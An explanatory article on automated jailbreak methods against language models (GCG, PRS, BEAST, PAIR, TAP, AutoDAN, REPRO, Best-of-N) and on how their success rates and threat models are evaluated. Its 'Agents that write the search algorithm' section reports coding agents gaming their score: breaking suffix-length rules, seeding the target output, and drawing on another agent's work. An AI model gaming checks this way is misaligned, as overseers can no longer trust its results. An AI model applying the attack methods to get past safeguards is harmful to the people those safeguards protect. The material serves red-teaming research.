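# Automated adversarial attacks on language models: how they are generated and how to evaluate them

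## What an automated attack is and how one is tested

An automated adversarial attack on a language model is a computer search for inputs that make the model do something its developer tried to prevent, such as giving instructions for making a weapon. A program proposes an input, sends it to the model, grades the reply, and uses the grade to propose a better input. *Against The Achilles' Heel*, a survey by Lin, Mu and colleagues (2025), treats all such methods as searches through a vast space of possible prompts for the few regions where the model misbehaves. An attacker and a tester can run the same search, which developers call red teaming when they run it against their own models to find and repair weaknesses.

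### Refusal training and where it fails

Developers first train a chat model to predict text in a very large and varied body of writing. They then train it on examples of good replies, and after that by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's replies and the training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The model learns to refuse in these later stages, when developers include harmful requests and reward it for declining them. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how this worked at OpenAI, where the model was trained to comply fully if a request looked safe and to refuse outright if it looked unsafe.

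The decision to answer or refuse therefore depends on how a request looks. Yuan and colleagues gave OpenAI's model o3 two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic charge. o3 answered in full, with figures, when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused when the wording made a harmful purpose slightly plainer. For GPT-5, OpenAI switched from grading the request to grading the reply. The reward became the product of a helpfulness score and a safety score, each between 0 and 1, so a clearly unsafe reply gets no reward even if it is helpful, while a general, harmless answer can still get some. In a controlled comparison, this change made replies safer when the user's purpose was ambiguous and left safety about the same on openly malicious requests.

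*Jailbroken* (Wei and colleagues, 2023) traced the failures of safety training to two causes, which *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) restates. The first is competing objectives. The model has learned to be both helpful and safe, and an attacker can phrase a request so that the model puts helpfulness first. The second is mismatched generalisation. A model learns its general abilities from an enormous range of text but its safety behaviour from a much smaller set of examples, so it can understand some inputs that it never learned to refuse. For example, *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 was vulnerable to requests in languages with little training data.

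Later work has found the same gap elsewhere. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* (2025) analyses why refusal training fails on attacks unlike its training data, and *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) reports that refusals learned in text do not always carry over when a current frontier model controls a robot. The robot study used one wording per task and small samples, so it is better evidence that the gap exists than of its size.

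Because of such gaps, developers put other safeguards around the model. Anthropic trains its Claude models to refuse requests about producing chemical or biological weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company acknowledged that the models remained vulnerable and described an added layer of filters. The filters are usually language models themselves. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes them as versions of Claude prompted or fine-tuned to detect particular violations of its usage policy in real time.

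### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and accidents

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content or take actions its safeguards are meant to prevent. The attacker is normally the person typing it. In a prompt injection, the attacker is usually someone else, who has planted instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or a database entry, and the user is the victim. Lin and colleagues give the example of a planted instruction that tricks a model into sending private information to a malicious address. The action itself need not be forbidden, since the user may want the model to send information at other times, but here the model is doing it for the attacker.

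Usage is looser than these definitions suggest. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, which describes tests by American and British government teams, applies "prompt injection" to hidden instructions that got past Anthropic's early classifiers. The company says it has patched this weakness. When comparing two injection results, it helps to check whether the instructions targeted an assistant working for someone or the filter guarding it.

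Models also fail with no attacker present. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used one language model to write half a million questions that might open a casual conversation, then put them to a DeepMind chatbot. The chatbot gave offensive replies to 3.7% of them (18,444), although only about 2.3% of the questions were themselves offensive. Perez and colleagues required well-formed, natural questions because they wanted to find failures that users might encounter. Hostile users, by contrast, deliberately provoked Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which sent racist and sexually charged tweets to more than 50,000 followers before Microsoft took it down.

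Ordinary failures and failures under attack need different measurements. A failure rate over ordinary questions estimates how often ordinary users will encounter failures, provided the test questions resemble theirs. It is a poor guide to what a determined attacker can do, because the attacker chooses questions deliberately and can keep trying until one works. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) make this distinction in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, where they write that current training provides average-case safety but not safety against an adversary.

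### From request to score

A test of an automated attack begins with a behaviour, which is one forbidden request or task from a fixed list. An attack generator turns the behaviour into a candidate input. The target, which is the model and any filters around it, receives the input. The filters may read the input, the reply or both. A judge (a keyword rule, a trained classifier, a language model or a person) decides whether the reply counts as a success for the attacker. Finally, the tester combines the judge's decisions into a score, usually the attack success rate. Most modern systems also feed results back to the generator. Purpura and colleagues describe the common design as a loop in which the judge's verdict returns to the generator, which revises the attack and tries again.

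Boreiko and colleagues state the attacker's goal formally. Let x be a request that the model M should refuse. The attacker looks for another input x', with the same intent as x, such that

J(M(x'), x) = 1

Here M(x') is the model's reply to the new input, and J is the judge, which returns 1 for a successful attack and 0 otherwise. The attack is a procedure that transforms x into x' over some number of steps. If the target includes filters, M stands for the model and filters together, and a blocked input produces a reply with no harmful content.

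The judge compares the reply with the original request, x, rather than the disguised one, x', because a generator that keeps rewriting a request can drift away from the original. If x' has become a harmless question, the model will answer it, and a judge that checked only whether the model complied would record a success. Comparing the reply with x catches this drift if the judge is good, but no judge is good enough to settle every case. Boreiko and colleagues point out that a perfect judge would amount to a solution to the jailbreak problem, since a developer could run it on every reply and withhold whatever it flagged.

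Suppose the behaviour is "explain how to make toxic substance S". The tester first sends the request unchanged, and the model refuses, which confirms that it doesn't comply without an attack. The generator rewrites the request, but the input filter blocks the new version. Another rewrite passes the filter, but the model only explains in general terms why S is dangerous. The judge compares this response with the original request and returns 0 because it contains no instructions. The generator keeps rewriting the request until, on the fortieth attempt, the input passes the filter, the model gives the instructions, the output filter misses them, and the judge returns 1. The attack success rate is 100% if counted by behaviours, because the attack succeeded on the only one tested, but 2.5% if counted by attempts, because only one in forty succeeded. A reader who doesn't know which rate a paper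 uses can misjudge the result by a factor of forty.

### What the attacker knows and may do

The example left out most of what a reader needs to interpret its result, namely who the attacker was supposed to be, what they could see and how many attempts they were allowed. A threat model supplies this information by setting out the attacker's goal, access, knowledge and budget, along with the defences in place. Boreiko and colleagues recount that researchers on image recognition agreed early on a threat model in which the attacker may change an image's pixels only within a small fixed distance, too little for a person to notice. Text has no such natural limit, and attacks on language models range from strings of gibberish to persuasive essays, so each research group has tended to set its own rules.

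The threat model that Boreiko and colleagues propose shows how specific the rules have to be. The attacker sends a single message and receives a single reply. The attacker may not write the opening of the model's reply, remove the developer's standing instructions or alter the format of the conversation. Inputs must also pass a filter that rejects unnatural text, and the tester reports the total computation each attack used. But the attacker may inspect the model's weights, which few real attackers on a commercial service could do. The threat model allows this because a model that withstands an attacker with this access should also withstand one who knows less.

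Access varies more than any other term in these statements.

| Access | What the attacker receives | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | The weights, and gradients computed from them | Models whose weights are public; a developer's own tests |
| Black-box with scores | Replies, plus numbers such as word probabilities or a filter's harm score | Services that expose such numbers; a developer's own tests |
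| Black-box with replies only | The text of each reply | An ordinary account |
| Block-or-pass signal only | Whether the filter blocked the input | Attacks on the filter itself |

Gradients show, for each part of the input, roughly which change would make the wanted reply more probable. Scores don't show which change to make, but they do show whether one failed attempt came closer than another. An attacker who sees only the replies has to get that information another way, typically by running their own judge. Perez and colleagues did this in 2022, with a method that needed a separate classifier to grade the chatbot's replies but no access to its internals.

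A block-or-pass signal is the least informative kind, a single yes or no, but it can still guide a search. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) developed a fully automated attack that works from this signal. The attack produced universal jailbreaks, which work with little change on most requests in a domain, against filters that Anthropic and OpenAI had deployed.

Testers can vary the defences as well as the access. Anthropic gave the government teams versions of its system ranging from unprotected to fully protected. By comparing them, testers can distinguish what the model refuses by itself from what only the filters stop, which they could not do by testing only the finished product.

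### From one red model to whole campaigns

Before 2022 most testers wrote their test cases by hand, and existing automatic methods tended to produce unintelligible strings. Perez and colleagues instead used a "red" language model to write questions for the target model, and a classifier to judge the replies. They also trained the red model by reinforcement learning to provoke more offensive replies. Its success rate rose above 40%, but 78% of its questions now contained the same word because it repeatedly exploited one weakness. In 2023 Zou and colleagues introduced GCG, a method that uses gradients to find a suffix to append to a forbidden request. These suffixes were also unintelligible, but far more effective than the earlier strings, and some found on open models also worked on closed ones. Interest grew quickly after that. Lin and colleagues count two papers on red teaming in January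 2023 and 57 in February 2024.

The many attack methods were hard to compare because each was tested on its own list of requests, so in 2024 researchers introduced standard benchmarks such as HarmBench, which has a shared set of behaviours and a shared judge. By 2025 general-purpose chat models had become capable attackers. *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak* (2025) reports success rates on HarmBench of 93.0% for an attacker built from Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and 91.0% for one built from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 98.0% for people, though older automated methods still did better against models with special defensive training. In 2026 agents began to run whole attack campaigns. *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing* (Skye and Eam, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Anvil system uses Claude to search for jailbreaks autonomously and to design better safeguards.

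Attacks are automated partly to save money. Perez and colleagues noted that paying people to write test cases limits how many there can be and how much they differ, and Purpura and colleagues add that crowds of hired testers tend to fall back on templates. Time is now the more pressing reason. According to the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, in *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), Anthropic estimates that attackers may spend weeks or months on a released model, while the developer has hours or days to finish testing before release. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company's automated search of its biological-weapons filters takes 24 to 48 hours, compared with weeks to months for the people in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the weaknesses they report.

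Human testers are still useful, even though automated attacks are faster. Lin and colleagues observe that automatic searches scale well but often lack diversity, and they recommend using strategies people have discovered to guide the search into new regions. Anvil's operators can give it such strategies to start from, and it adapts them according to the target's replies.

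## Attacks found by searching over tokens

GCG, a 2023 method, adds a suffix to a forbidden request. It changes the suffix one token at a time and keeps the changes that make the model more likely to agree. Many later attacks do the same and differ mainly in how they choose the next change.

### Tokens and the size of the search

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens. An attacker who may add 20 tokens therefore has 32,000^20 strings to choose from, or roughly 10^90.

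The search is also discrete. An attacker trying to fool an image classifier can change every pixel slightly, check the effect and adjust again, but an attacker searching over tokens can only keep each token or replace it with a different one.

A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, which can be adjusted gradually. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, report that it is easy to attack a model by adjusting these numbers directly. But the adjusted numbers usually match no real token, so they can't be entered into public chat services, which accept only text. Two earlier methods searched over such values and then converted the result into tokens, but neither could make an open model produce any of 100 harmful strings exactly.

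### Greedy coordinate gradient

In a greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) attack, the attacker searches for a suffix that makes the model begin its reply by agreeing and restating the request. Zou and colleagues chose this target because a harmful request has many possible answers, while an agreeing opening looks much the same for every request. A model that has begun by agreeing also tends to go on to answer. The opening restates the request because a suffix could also make "Sure" more likely by changing the subject to something harmless.

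Let q be the request, s the suffix, and y the wanted opening, made up of tokens y₁ to yₘ. The attack looks for the suffix that minimises

L(s) = −log p(y | q, s) = −[log p(y₁ | q, s) + log p(y₂ | q, s, y₁) + … + log p(yₘ | q, s, y₁ … yₘ₋₁)]

Here p is the probability that the model assigns to the opening, token by token, and L is the loss. A loss of 0 means the model is certain to begin with the opening, and a loss of 2.30 means the probability is 10%.

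For a 20-token suffix, testing every possible single-token swap would take about 640,000 runs of the model. GCG reduces this number by using gradients to estimate how placing each token in the vocabulary at each position would change the loss. It shortlists the most promising tokens for each position, then runs the model on a random sample of these swaps to get their true losses. It adopts the best swap in the sample, computes new gradients and repeats the process.

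In this invented example, the vocabulary has six tokens, A to F, and the current suffix is A B C, with a loss of 2.30. There are 15 possible single-token swaps. The program shortlists six, two for each position, and tests four of them.

| Swap | Change in loss estimated from the gradient | True loss | Probability of the wanted opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1, A to D | −0.9 | 2.41 | 9% |
| Position 1, A to F | −0.4 | 2.12 | 12% |
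| Position 2, B to E | −0.6 | 1.61 | 20% |
| Position 3, C to A | −0.3 | 2.25 | 11% |

The program replaces B with E, so the suffix becomes A E C and the probability of the opening the attacker wants rises from 10% to 20%. Replacing A with D had the best estimated effect but increased the loss. A gradient describes the effect of very small changes, but swapping a token is a large change, so GCG uses the estimates only to decide which swaps to test.

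Zou and colleagues tested 512 swaps at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 candidates for one suffix. They wrote a benchmark, AdvBench, with 500 harmful strings and 500 harmful behaviours. GCG succeeded on 99% of behaviours for Vicuna, an open model trained on ChatGPT's replies, and 56% for Llama 2 (both with 7 billion parameters). They also searched for a single suffix that would work on 25 behaviours at once. The resulting suffixes worked on 98% of 100 new behaviours for Vicuna and 84% for Llama 2. On Llama 2, one general suffix therefore did better than suffixes tailored to each request. This suggests that many of the tailored searches missed suffixes that would have worked, and that a failed search is weak evidence that no attack exists.

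GCG differs only slightly from an earlier method, AutoPrompt. AutoPrompt chooses one position and then tests tokens for it, while GCG compares swaps across all positions. With this change and the same number of candidates per step, Vicuna's rate of exactly reproducing harmful strings rose from 25% to 88%, and Llama 2's rose from 3% to 57%.

### Searching without gradients

Attackers usually can't get gradients from commercial services, but some services show the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) introduces an attack that needs only these probabilities. Other researchers call it PRS, for prompt and random search. It changes a few neighbouring tokens at a random place in the suffix and keeps the change if the first word of an agreeing reply becomes more probable.

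The "prompt" in the name is a hand-written template that surrounds the request. It accounts for much of the attack's success, so the results can't be credited entirely to automated search. On 50 AdvBench requests, the template alone succeeded every time against GPT-3.5 Turbo. On Llama 2 (7B), the template alone never succeeded, and adding random search raised the success rate to 50%. The rate reached 100% when each search started from a suffix that had already worked on an easier request.

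Random search takes little compute if it starts from a good suffix. Andriushchenko and colleagues report that 4,000 steps against Llama 3 (8B) took 20.9 minutes on one data-centre GPU. With such a suffix, most requests needed fewer than 200 steps, or about a minute at that speed. But the search depends on accurate probabilities from the model. OpenAI's service returned different probabilities for identical queries, so some changes looked like improvements only by chance. Anthropic's service showed no probabilities, which ruled out a direct search.

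Other researchers wanted suffixes that were faster to find and easier to read. A filter can catch GCG's suffixes by their high perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. *Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute* (Sadasivan, Saha and colleagues, 2024) introduced BEAST, which builds the suffix one token at a time from tokens to which the target assigns a high probability. It needs the target's next-token probabilities and the probability of the wanted opening, but no gradients.

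BEAST uses beam search, a standard method of building text step by step while keeping several versions. With 15 versions, it extends each partial suffix with 15 different tokens, drawn at random according to the model's predictions, then scores the 225 results by their loss and keeps the best 15. It repeats this until the suffix has 40 tokens. It scores about 9,000 candidates in total, compared with 256,000 for a full run of GCG. Keeping more versions raises the success rate but makes the attack slower and the text less natural. On Vicuna (7B), BEAST succeeded on 66% of behaviours in ten seconds each with 3 versions, and on 98% in 2.65 minutes each with 15.

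With one minute per behaviour, BEAST's success rate was 89% on Vicuna but only 9% on Llama 2, and a second minute raised the Llama 2 rate to 12%. It also scored 99% or 100% on Guanaco, Falcon and Pythia, but these models complied with at least 93% of the requests without an attack. Sadasivan and colleagues used a generous rule, counting a success if any one of five replies contained no stock refusal phrase. When they checked this rule on 50 of Vicuna's replies, human raters found that 96% gave the harmful information.

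An attacker can use the same searches for other purposes by changing the loss. Sadasivan and colleagues used BEAST to search for suffixes that made Vicuna's answers to factual questions as improbable as possible. Human raters judged 52% of the answers wrong, up from 37%.

### When the loss falls but the model does not comply

The loss measures how likely the model is to begin by agreeing, which doesn't guarantee the harmful answer the attacker wants. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that very long suffixes, of about 60 tokens, often led the model to say "Sure" and then answer some unrelated request. These suffixes had a low loss, but the judge found nothing harmful in the responses.

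Najmuldeen and Mousavi (2026), in *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models*, ran GCG on models that can answer from an intermediate layer to save computation. When their version of Llama 3 answered from layer 18 or layer 21, GCG's final loss was fairly close to its final loss on the full model. However, GCG succeeded on 6 of 50 HarmBench behaviours (12%) at each of those layers, compared with 14 of 50 (28%) on the full model.

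A poor choice of loss can also make a model look safer than it is. Wang and Qi (2025), in *Augmented Adversarial Trigger Learning*, kept GCG's way of swapping tokens but changed the objective. Their loss gives more weight to the parts of the target response's opening to which the model currently assigns the lowest probability, mostly formatting words that recur across requests. They also added a penalty for the word "I", which appears in most refusals, and reworded the target openings. Success on Llama 2 rose from 66% of behaviours to 99.5%, and the average search shrank from 534 steps to 41, which shows that much of the model's apparent resistance to GCG had come from GCG's objective.

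### Carrying a string to another model

An attacker without access to a model's weights can search for an attack on an open model and then try it on the closed one. Zou and colleagues found suffixes using two open models, Vicuna and Guanaco, and tested them on five commercial models with 388 behaviours.

| Target | Request alone | Best of three short suffixes | At least one of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
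| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The fourth suffix was the three short ones joined together. In the last column, an attack counts as successful if any of the four suffixes worked, so the figures are higher than a single suffix would achieve. Zou and colleagues also checked eight of PaLM 2's replies to each input, which gave the attack eight chances to succeed.

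The suffixes transferred best to GPT-3.5, probably because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's replies and so resembled it. Zou and colleagues thought this resemblance might make newer models look more robust by comparison than they were. They also found that success on the commercial models rose during the first half of a 500-step search and then declined, although the loss on the open models did not get worse. The later steps fitted the suffix to peculiarities of the models used in the search.

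The same attack can work on one model and fail on a closely related one. Andriushchenko and colleagues took a suffix found on GPT-4, put it in their template and tried it on Anthropic's models. It succeeded on all 50 requests with Claude 3 Sonnet and on none with Claude 3 Opus, though they made up to 100 attempts per request. A tester therefore can't assume that a result for one model in a family holds for another. All these figures come from models released in 2023 and 2024, so they show that transfer can work, but not how often it works on today's commercial models.

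### Agents that write the search algorithm

GCG has had more than 30 successors, most of them designed by people. *Claudini* (2026) instead gave the design work to coding agents, which are language models that can write and run programs. The agents wrote search algorithms, which then produced the jailbreak suffixes.

Each agent received a library of 33 earlier methods, their results, and a script that scored new methods under a fixed limit on computation. It read the results, proposed a variant, programmed it, ran it, and used the score to plan the next one. Most experiments used Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers then ran the finished algorithms on targets the agent had never seen. All the attacks were white-box.

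One experiment targeted GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight filter from OpenAI that labels messages as safe or unsafe. The agent developed its methods on a single harmful request. Every method was then tested, with the same amount of computation, on 40 other requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best earlier method got the filter to label 48% of these as safe, while methods from two independent runs of the agent reached 75% and 80%. An attacker who got past the filter would still have to get an answer from the model behind it.

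The other experiment tested whether an algorithm could carry over to a new task. The agent worked on three small open models, and its methods had to make the models output random tokens, so that tricks specific to jailbreaking would not help. The researchers then used the resulting methods for prompt injection against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist it. An attack succeeded if the model output a fixed word instead of doing what its user had asked. The agent's best method succeeded on all 50 test instructions, compared with 82% for the best earlier method. The algorithm carried over to the new task, but it still needed the new model's weights to find its suffixes.

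Lack of tuning does not explain why the earlier methods lost. The researchers ran a standard tuning program on 25 of them, with 100 trials each, and Opus beat the best result by its sixth experiment. On held-out random targets, its two best methods had an average loss of 1.85 across five models, against 2.51 for the best tuned method. But on Llama 2 they did worse than tuned GCG, with losses of 4.17 and 4.49 against 3.05.

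*Claudini* also compared four agents on the random-token task, using the model Qwen-2.5-7B. Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 are Chinese models. Lower losses are better.

| Designer of the method | Loss on targets used in development | Loss on held-out targets |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.06 | 2.10 |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.89 | 3.64 |
| People, with automatic tuning | 1.70 | 2.45 |

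Opus and Kimi independently combined the same two published methods. Most of the agents' progress came from recombining and tuning earlier ideas, and the few new ideas were mainly ways to escape when a search got stuck. The agents did much worse when the researchers supplied only GCG instead of the library. Opus's best loss during development was 2.12 instead of 0.12, and GPT-5.5's was 6.03 instead of 1.06. Both agents still had internet access, and Opus used it to find another published method, so this comparison does not show what an agent could invent alone.

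The agents also looked for ways to improve the score without improving the attack. Late in one run, Opus began using suffixes longer than the rules allowed and starting each search from the previous best suffix. Its development loss fell sharply, but its results on held-out targets did not improve. GPT-5.5 found within eight attempts that it could place the target output in the starting suffix. The researchers told it to stop and left that method out of the comparison. In another run, GPT-5.5 found that a Claude agent was using the same GPUs and tried to build on that agent's solutions, so the researchers rewound the run. Several of these tricks would have been mistaken for better attacks without held-out targets and someone checking the methods.

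### Testing against last year's attacks

A defence can do well against a known attack because it has learned to recognise that attack. For example, GCG succeeded on only 6% of behaviours in HarmBench's tests of R2D2, a model trained to resist GCG. Andriushchenko and colleagues reached only 12% with their usual template and random search. They reasoned that the model had learned to refuse any prompt made of a request followed by a suffix, so they tried a template with a different structure. The new template alone reached 90%, and adding random search raised this to 100%. The 12% and 100% come from the same test, but the 6% comes from a different list of requests and a different judge.

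*Claudini* similarly shows that the choice of algorithm matters. Replacing the older searches with a better one raised the success rate against Meta-SecAlign from 82% to 100% with the same amount of computation. The success rate of a fixed set of older attacks is therefore only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. If those attacks fail, the defence may be strong or the attacks may be out of date.

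*Claudini* argues that any new defence should at least withstand an agent that develops attacks against it. Cost is not a major obstacle, since each run used a subscription of at most $200 a month and five data-centre GPUs. The paper also argues that researchers should compare new attacks with well-tuned versions of old ones, because an untuned baseline makes a new method look better than it is.

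This standard is easiest to apply when the tester has the model's weights. An outside tester of a closed service must either try a suffix found on another model, which may not transfer, or use an attack guided only by the model's replies.

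## Attacks written by language models

A tester who sees only a model's replies can't compute the model's gradients, but can have a second language model write the attacks. The tester gives this attacker model a forbidden request, and it writes a prompt meant to make the target answer, trying again if the target refuses. Its prompts are ordinary sentences, so they usually get past the perplexity filters that catch GCG's suffixes, and a person reading them can often tell which weakness they exploited.

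### Propose, test, score, revise

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), which set the pattern for many later methods. After each failed attempt, the attacker model receives its previous prompt, the target's reply and the judge's score, then writes a new prompt.

The attacker model receives the whole history of its attempts, while the target receives each prompt as the start of a new conversation. When the target refuses, the attacker model has to guess what to change based on the refusal's wording. It may guess wrong and keep refining an approach that doesn't work, so many short searches can be better than one long one. Chao and colleagues used 30 separate conversations of at most three attempts each, for up to 90 queries per behaviour.

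They tested PAIR on 100 behaviours. Mixtral, an open-weight model, wrote the attacks, and Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, judged the replies.

| Target | Behaviours on which PAIR succeeded | Average queries per success |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna (13B) | 88% | 10.0 |
| Gemini Pro | 73% | 23.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51% | 33.0 |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 23.7 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 4% | 56.0 |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 3% | 13.7 |
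| Claude 2.1 | 0% | none succeeded |

The last column counts only the queries spent on successful attacks. Claude Instant's average of 13.7 is lower than GPT-4's, but it covers only three behaviours, and PAIR failed on the other 97.

GCG succeeded on 56% of the same behaviours against Vicuna and 2% against Llama 2, and tested about 256,000 candidates for each behaviour. PAIR's prompts also transferred better to some models. Of the PAIR prompts that had worked on Vicuna, 27% worked on GPT-4, compared with 4% of GCG's suffixes. On GPT-3.5, GCG's suffixes did slightly better, at 57% compared with 52% for PAIR's prompts.

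In a single chain of revisions, a poor rewrite becomes the starting point for the next one. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) addressed this problem with TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning). In each round, the attacker model writes several variations of every surviving prompt, and a second model, the evaluator, discards those it rates unlikely to work. The program sends the rest to the target, and the evaluator scores the replies. If no prompt succeeds, the highest-scoring ones go on to the next round.

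TAP's first round of discarding requires no queries to the target, which is useful if the target is expensive or its operator limits how often it can be queried. On a subset of AdvBench, TAP succeeded against GPT-4 on 90% of requests with an average of 28.8 queries, while PAIR succeeded on 60% with an average of 37.7.

Mehrotra and colleagues also removed each part of the method in turn. Against GPT-4 Turbo, the full method succeeded on 84% of requests. Without branching, which left only one variation per round, the rate fell to 48%. Without pruning, success stayed within 12% of the full method's, but the attack needed nearly twice as many queries. Branching therefore accounted for most of the extra successes, and pruning for most of the reduction in queries.

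### Evolving a population of prompts

Genetic algorithms take branching further by keeping a population of attacks and combining them. *AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) starts with a jailbreak prompt written by people and has a language model reword it many times. In each generation, the program scores every prompt and keeps the best ones unchanged. It then picks parents, favouring high scorers, swaps sentences between them, and has the language model reword some of the offspring. It also records which words appear in high-scoring prompts and replaces near-synonyms in other prompts with them.

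AutoDAN's score is GCG's loss with the sign reversed, so although the attacks are readable, finding them requires the target's token probabilities.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *REPRO*, removed this requirement by scoring prompts with a judge that reads the replies. REPRO keeps a population of 24 prompts, of which the best three survive each generation. A small open model, Mistral 7B, rewrites prompts and merges techniques from two or three parents. The program also learns which strategies work, by giving each one a weight:

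w = 0.4 × past success + 0.4 × relevance + 0.2 × √(log N / n)

Past success combines the success rate and scores of the strategy's offspring. Relevance measures how well the strategy matches an analysis of the latest failures. N is the total number of times the program has used any of its strategies, and n is the number of times it has used this one. When N is 100, the last term adds 0.14 for a strategy used 10 times and 0.06 for one used 50 times, so the program continues to try strategies it has used less.

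REPRO succeeded on every behaviour for all 36 targets, including GPT-5-nano, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The search ran until the judge accepted a reply, and the same judge's verdicts determined the reported success rate. The 100% rate therefore means that the search always found a reply this judge accepted, however many queries that took. For the 211 behaviours with surviving query logs, the median was 24 queries, the mean was 161 and the maximum was 5,589.

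The median equals the size of the starting population, so attacks succeeded on more than half of these behaviours before any evolution took place. In most runs, the starting population could also include up to eight attacks that had already worked on other behaviours. To see what the evolutionary parts contributed, Alotaibi and Ahmed cleared the stored attacks, limited the search to 100 generations and switched off one part at a time. They ran each version once on 50 behaviours.

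| Version of REPRO | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.3 (70B) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 100% | 98% |
| No merging of parents | 90% | 90% |
| Strategies chosen at random | 88% | 90% |
| No survivors between generations | 90% | 94% |
| No analysis of refusals | 100% | 94% |

The largest gap in the table is six behaviours, and no single comparison was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Every weakened version still succeeded on at least 88% of behaviours. Most of the success seems to come from the parts all the versions share: a model that rewrites prompts, a judge, and up to about 2,100 queries.

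### Conversations and random changes

PAIR, TAP and REPRO start a new conversation with the target for each attempt, whereas a multi-turn attack continues the same conversation, so the target sees the earlier messages. The attacker model chooses its next message using the target's latest reply as feedback, and that reply may contain part of what the attacker wants. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes Crescendo, a well-known multi-turn attack, as a gradual move from harmless requests to harmful ones.

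Multi-turn attacks can build on partial progress, but they do not always do better than single-message attacks. *Red-TTT* (Hu, Li et al., 2026) compared several existing attacks on Llama 3 (8B) using HarmBench. The best of them, which uses a single message, succeeded on 44.5% of behaviours, while X-Teaming, a multi-turn method, succeeded on 21.5%. The comparison scored only the final prompt from each method, which may not suit attacks that depend on a whole conversation.

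An agent can also choose among existing attacks instead of writing its own. Dheekonda and colleagues at the security company Dreadnode built an agent that lets an operator describe a goal in ordinary language, then selects from more than 45 attacks, runs them and reports the results. It reached a success rate of about 85% on Meta's Llama Scout, using TAP and a set of ready-made ways to alter prompts.

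An attack at the other extreme doesn't use a language model to write its prompts. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) randomly changed the spelling and capitalisation of a request and sent the altered versions until one worked. The text looks odd but remains legible. The program doesn't use refusals to guide later changes, and it uses the judge only to decide when to stop.

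Best-of-N succeeded on 89% of 159 HarmBench behaviours for GPT-4o and 78% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with up to 10,000 attempts per behaviour. Asking Claude once, with the request unchanged, succeeded on 0.6%. Repeating the same request also works occasionally, because chat models choose their words partly at random. But over 500 attempts, randomly changing the request produced 3.5 to 22 times as many successes as repeating it unchanged, depending on the model.

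Successful prompts worked only about 20% of the time when Hughes and colleagues sent them again. Best-of-N therefore mostly finds prompts that sometimes work, and a developer who tries to reproduce a reported success once may well see a refusal. More attempts also help some behaviours far more than others. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), which studied a version combined with other techniques, found that some behaviours were elicited on nearly every attempt, while a long tail rarely were. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes the power law that Hughes and colleagues fitted to the relationship between success rate and number of attempts.

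| Generator | What it varies | What feedback it uses |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | One prompt, rewritten each round | The reply and the judge's score |
| TAP | Several rewrites of each surviving prompt | The evaluator's opinion before sending, and its score afterwards |
| AutoDAN | Sentences and words across a population | The probability of an agreeing opening |
| REPRO | Techniques across a population | The judge's score and the type of refusal |
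| Multi-turn attack | The next message in a conversation | The target's latest reply |
| Best-of-N | Spelling and capitalisation, at random | Only whether to stop |

### Training an attacker, and why it repeats itself

Unlike these methods, reinforcement learning changes the attacker model itself, using the judge's score as the reward, so that the attacker writes better attacks from the first attempt.

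The attacker that Perez and colleagues trained this way kept returning to one trick, and the reward itself encourages such repetition. Suppose an attacker has n possible attacks, uses attack i with probability pᵢ, and succeeds with it at rate sᵢ. Its average reward is

p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + pₙsₙ

This sum is largest when the attacker always uses the attack with the highest success rate. If one attack works 90% of the time and another 85%, every use of the second lowers the average. An attack that the attacker uses often also earns more rewards and so becomes more common, while one that it rarely tries has little chance to improve.

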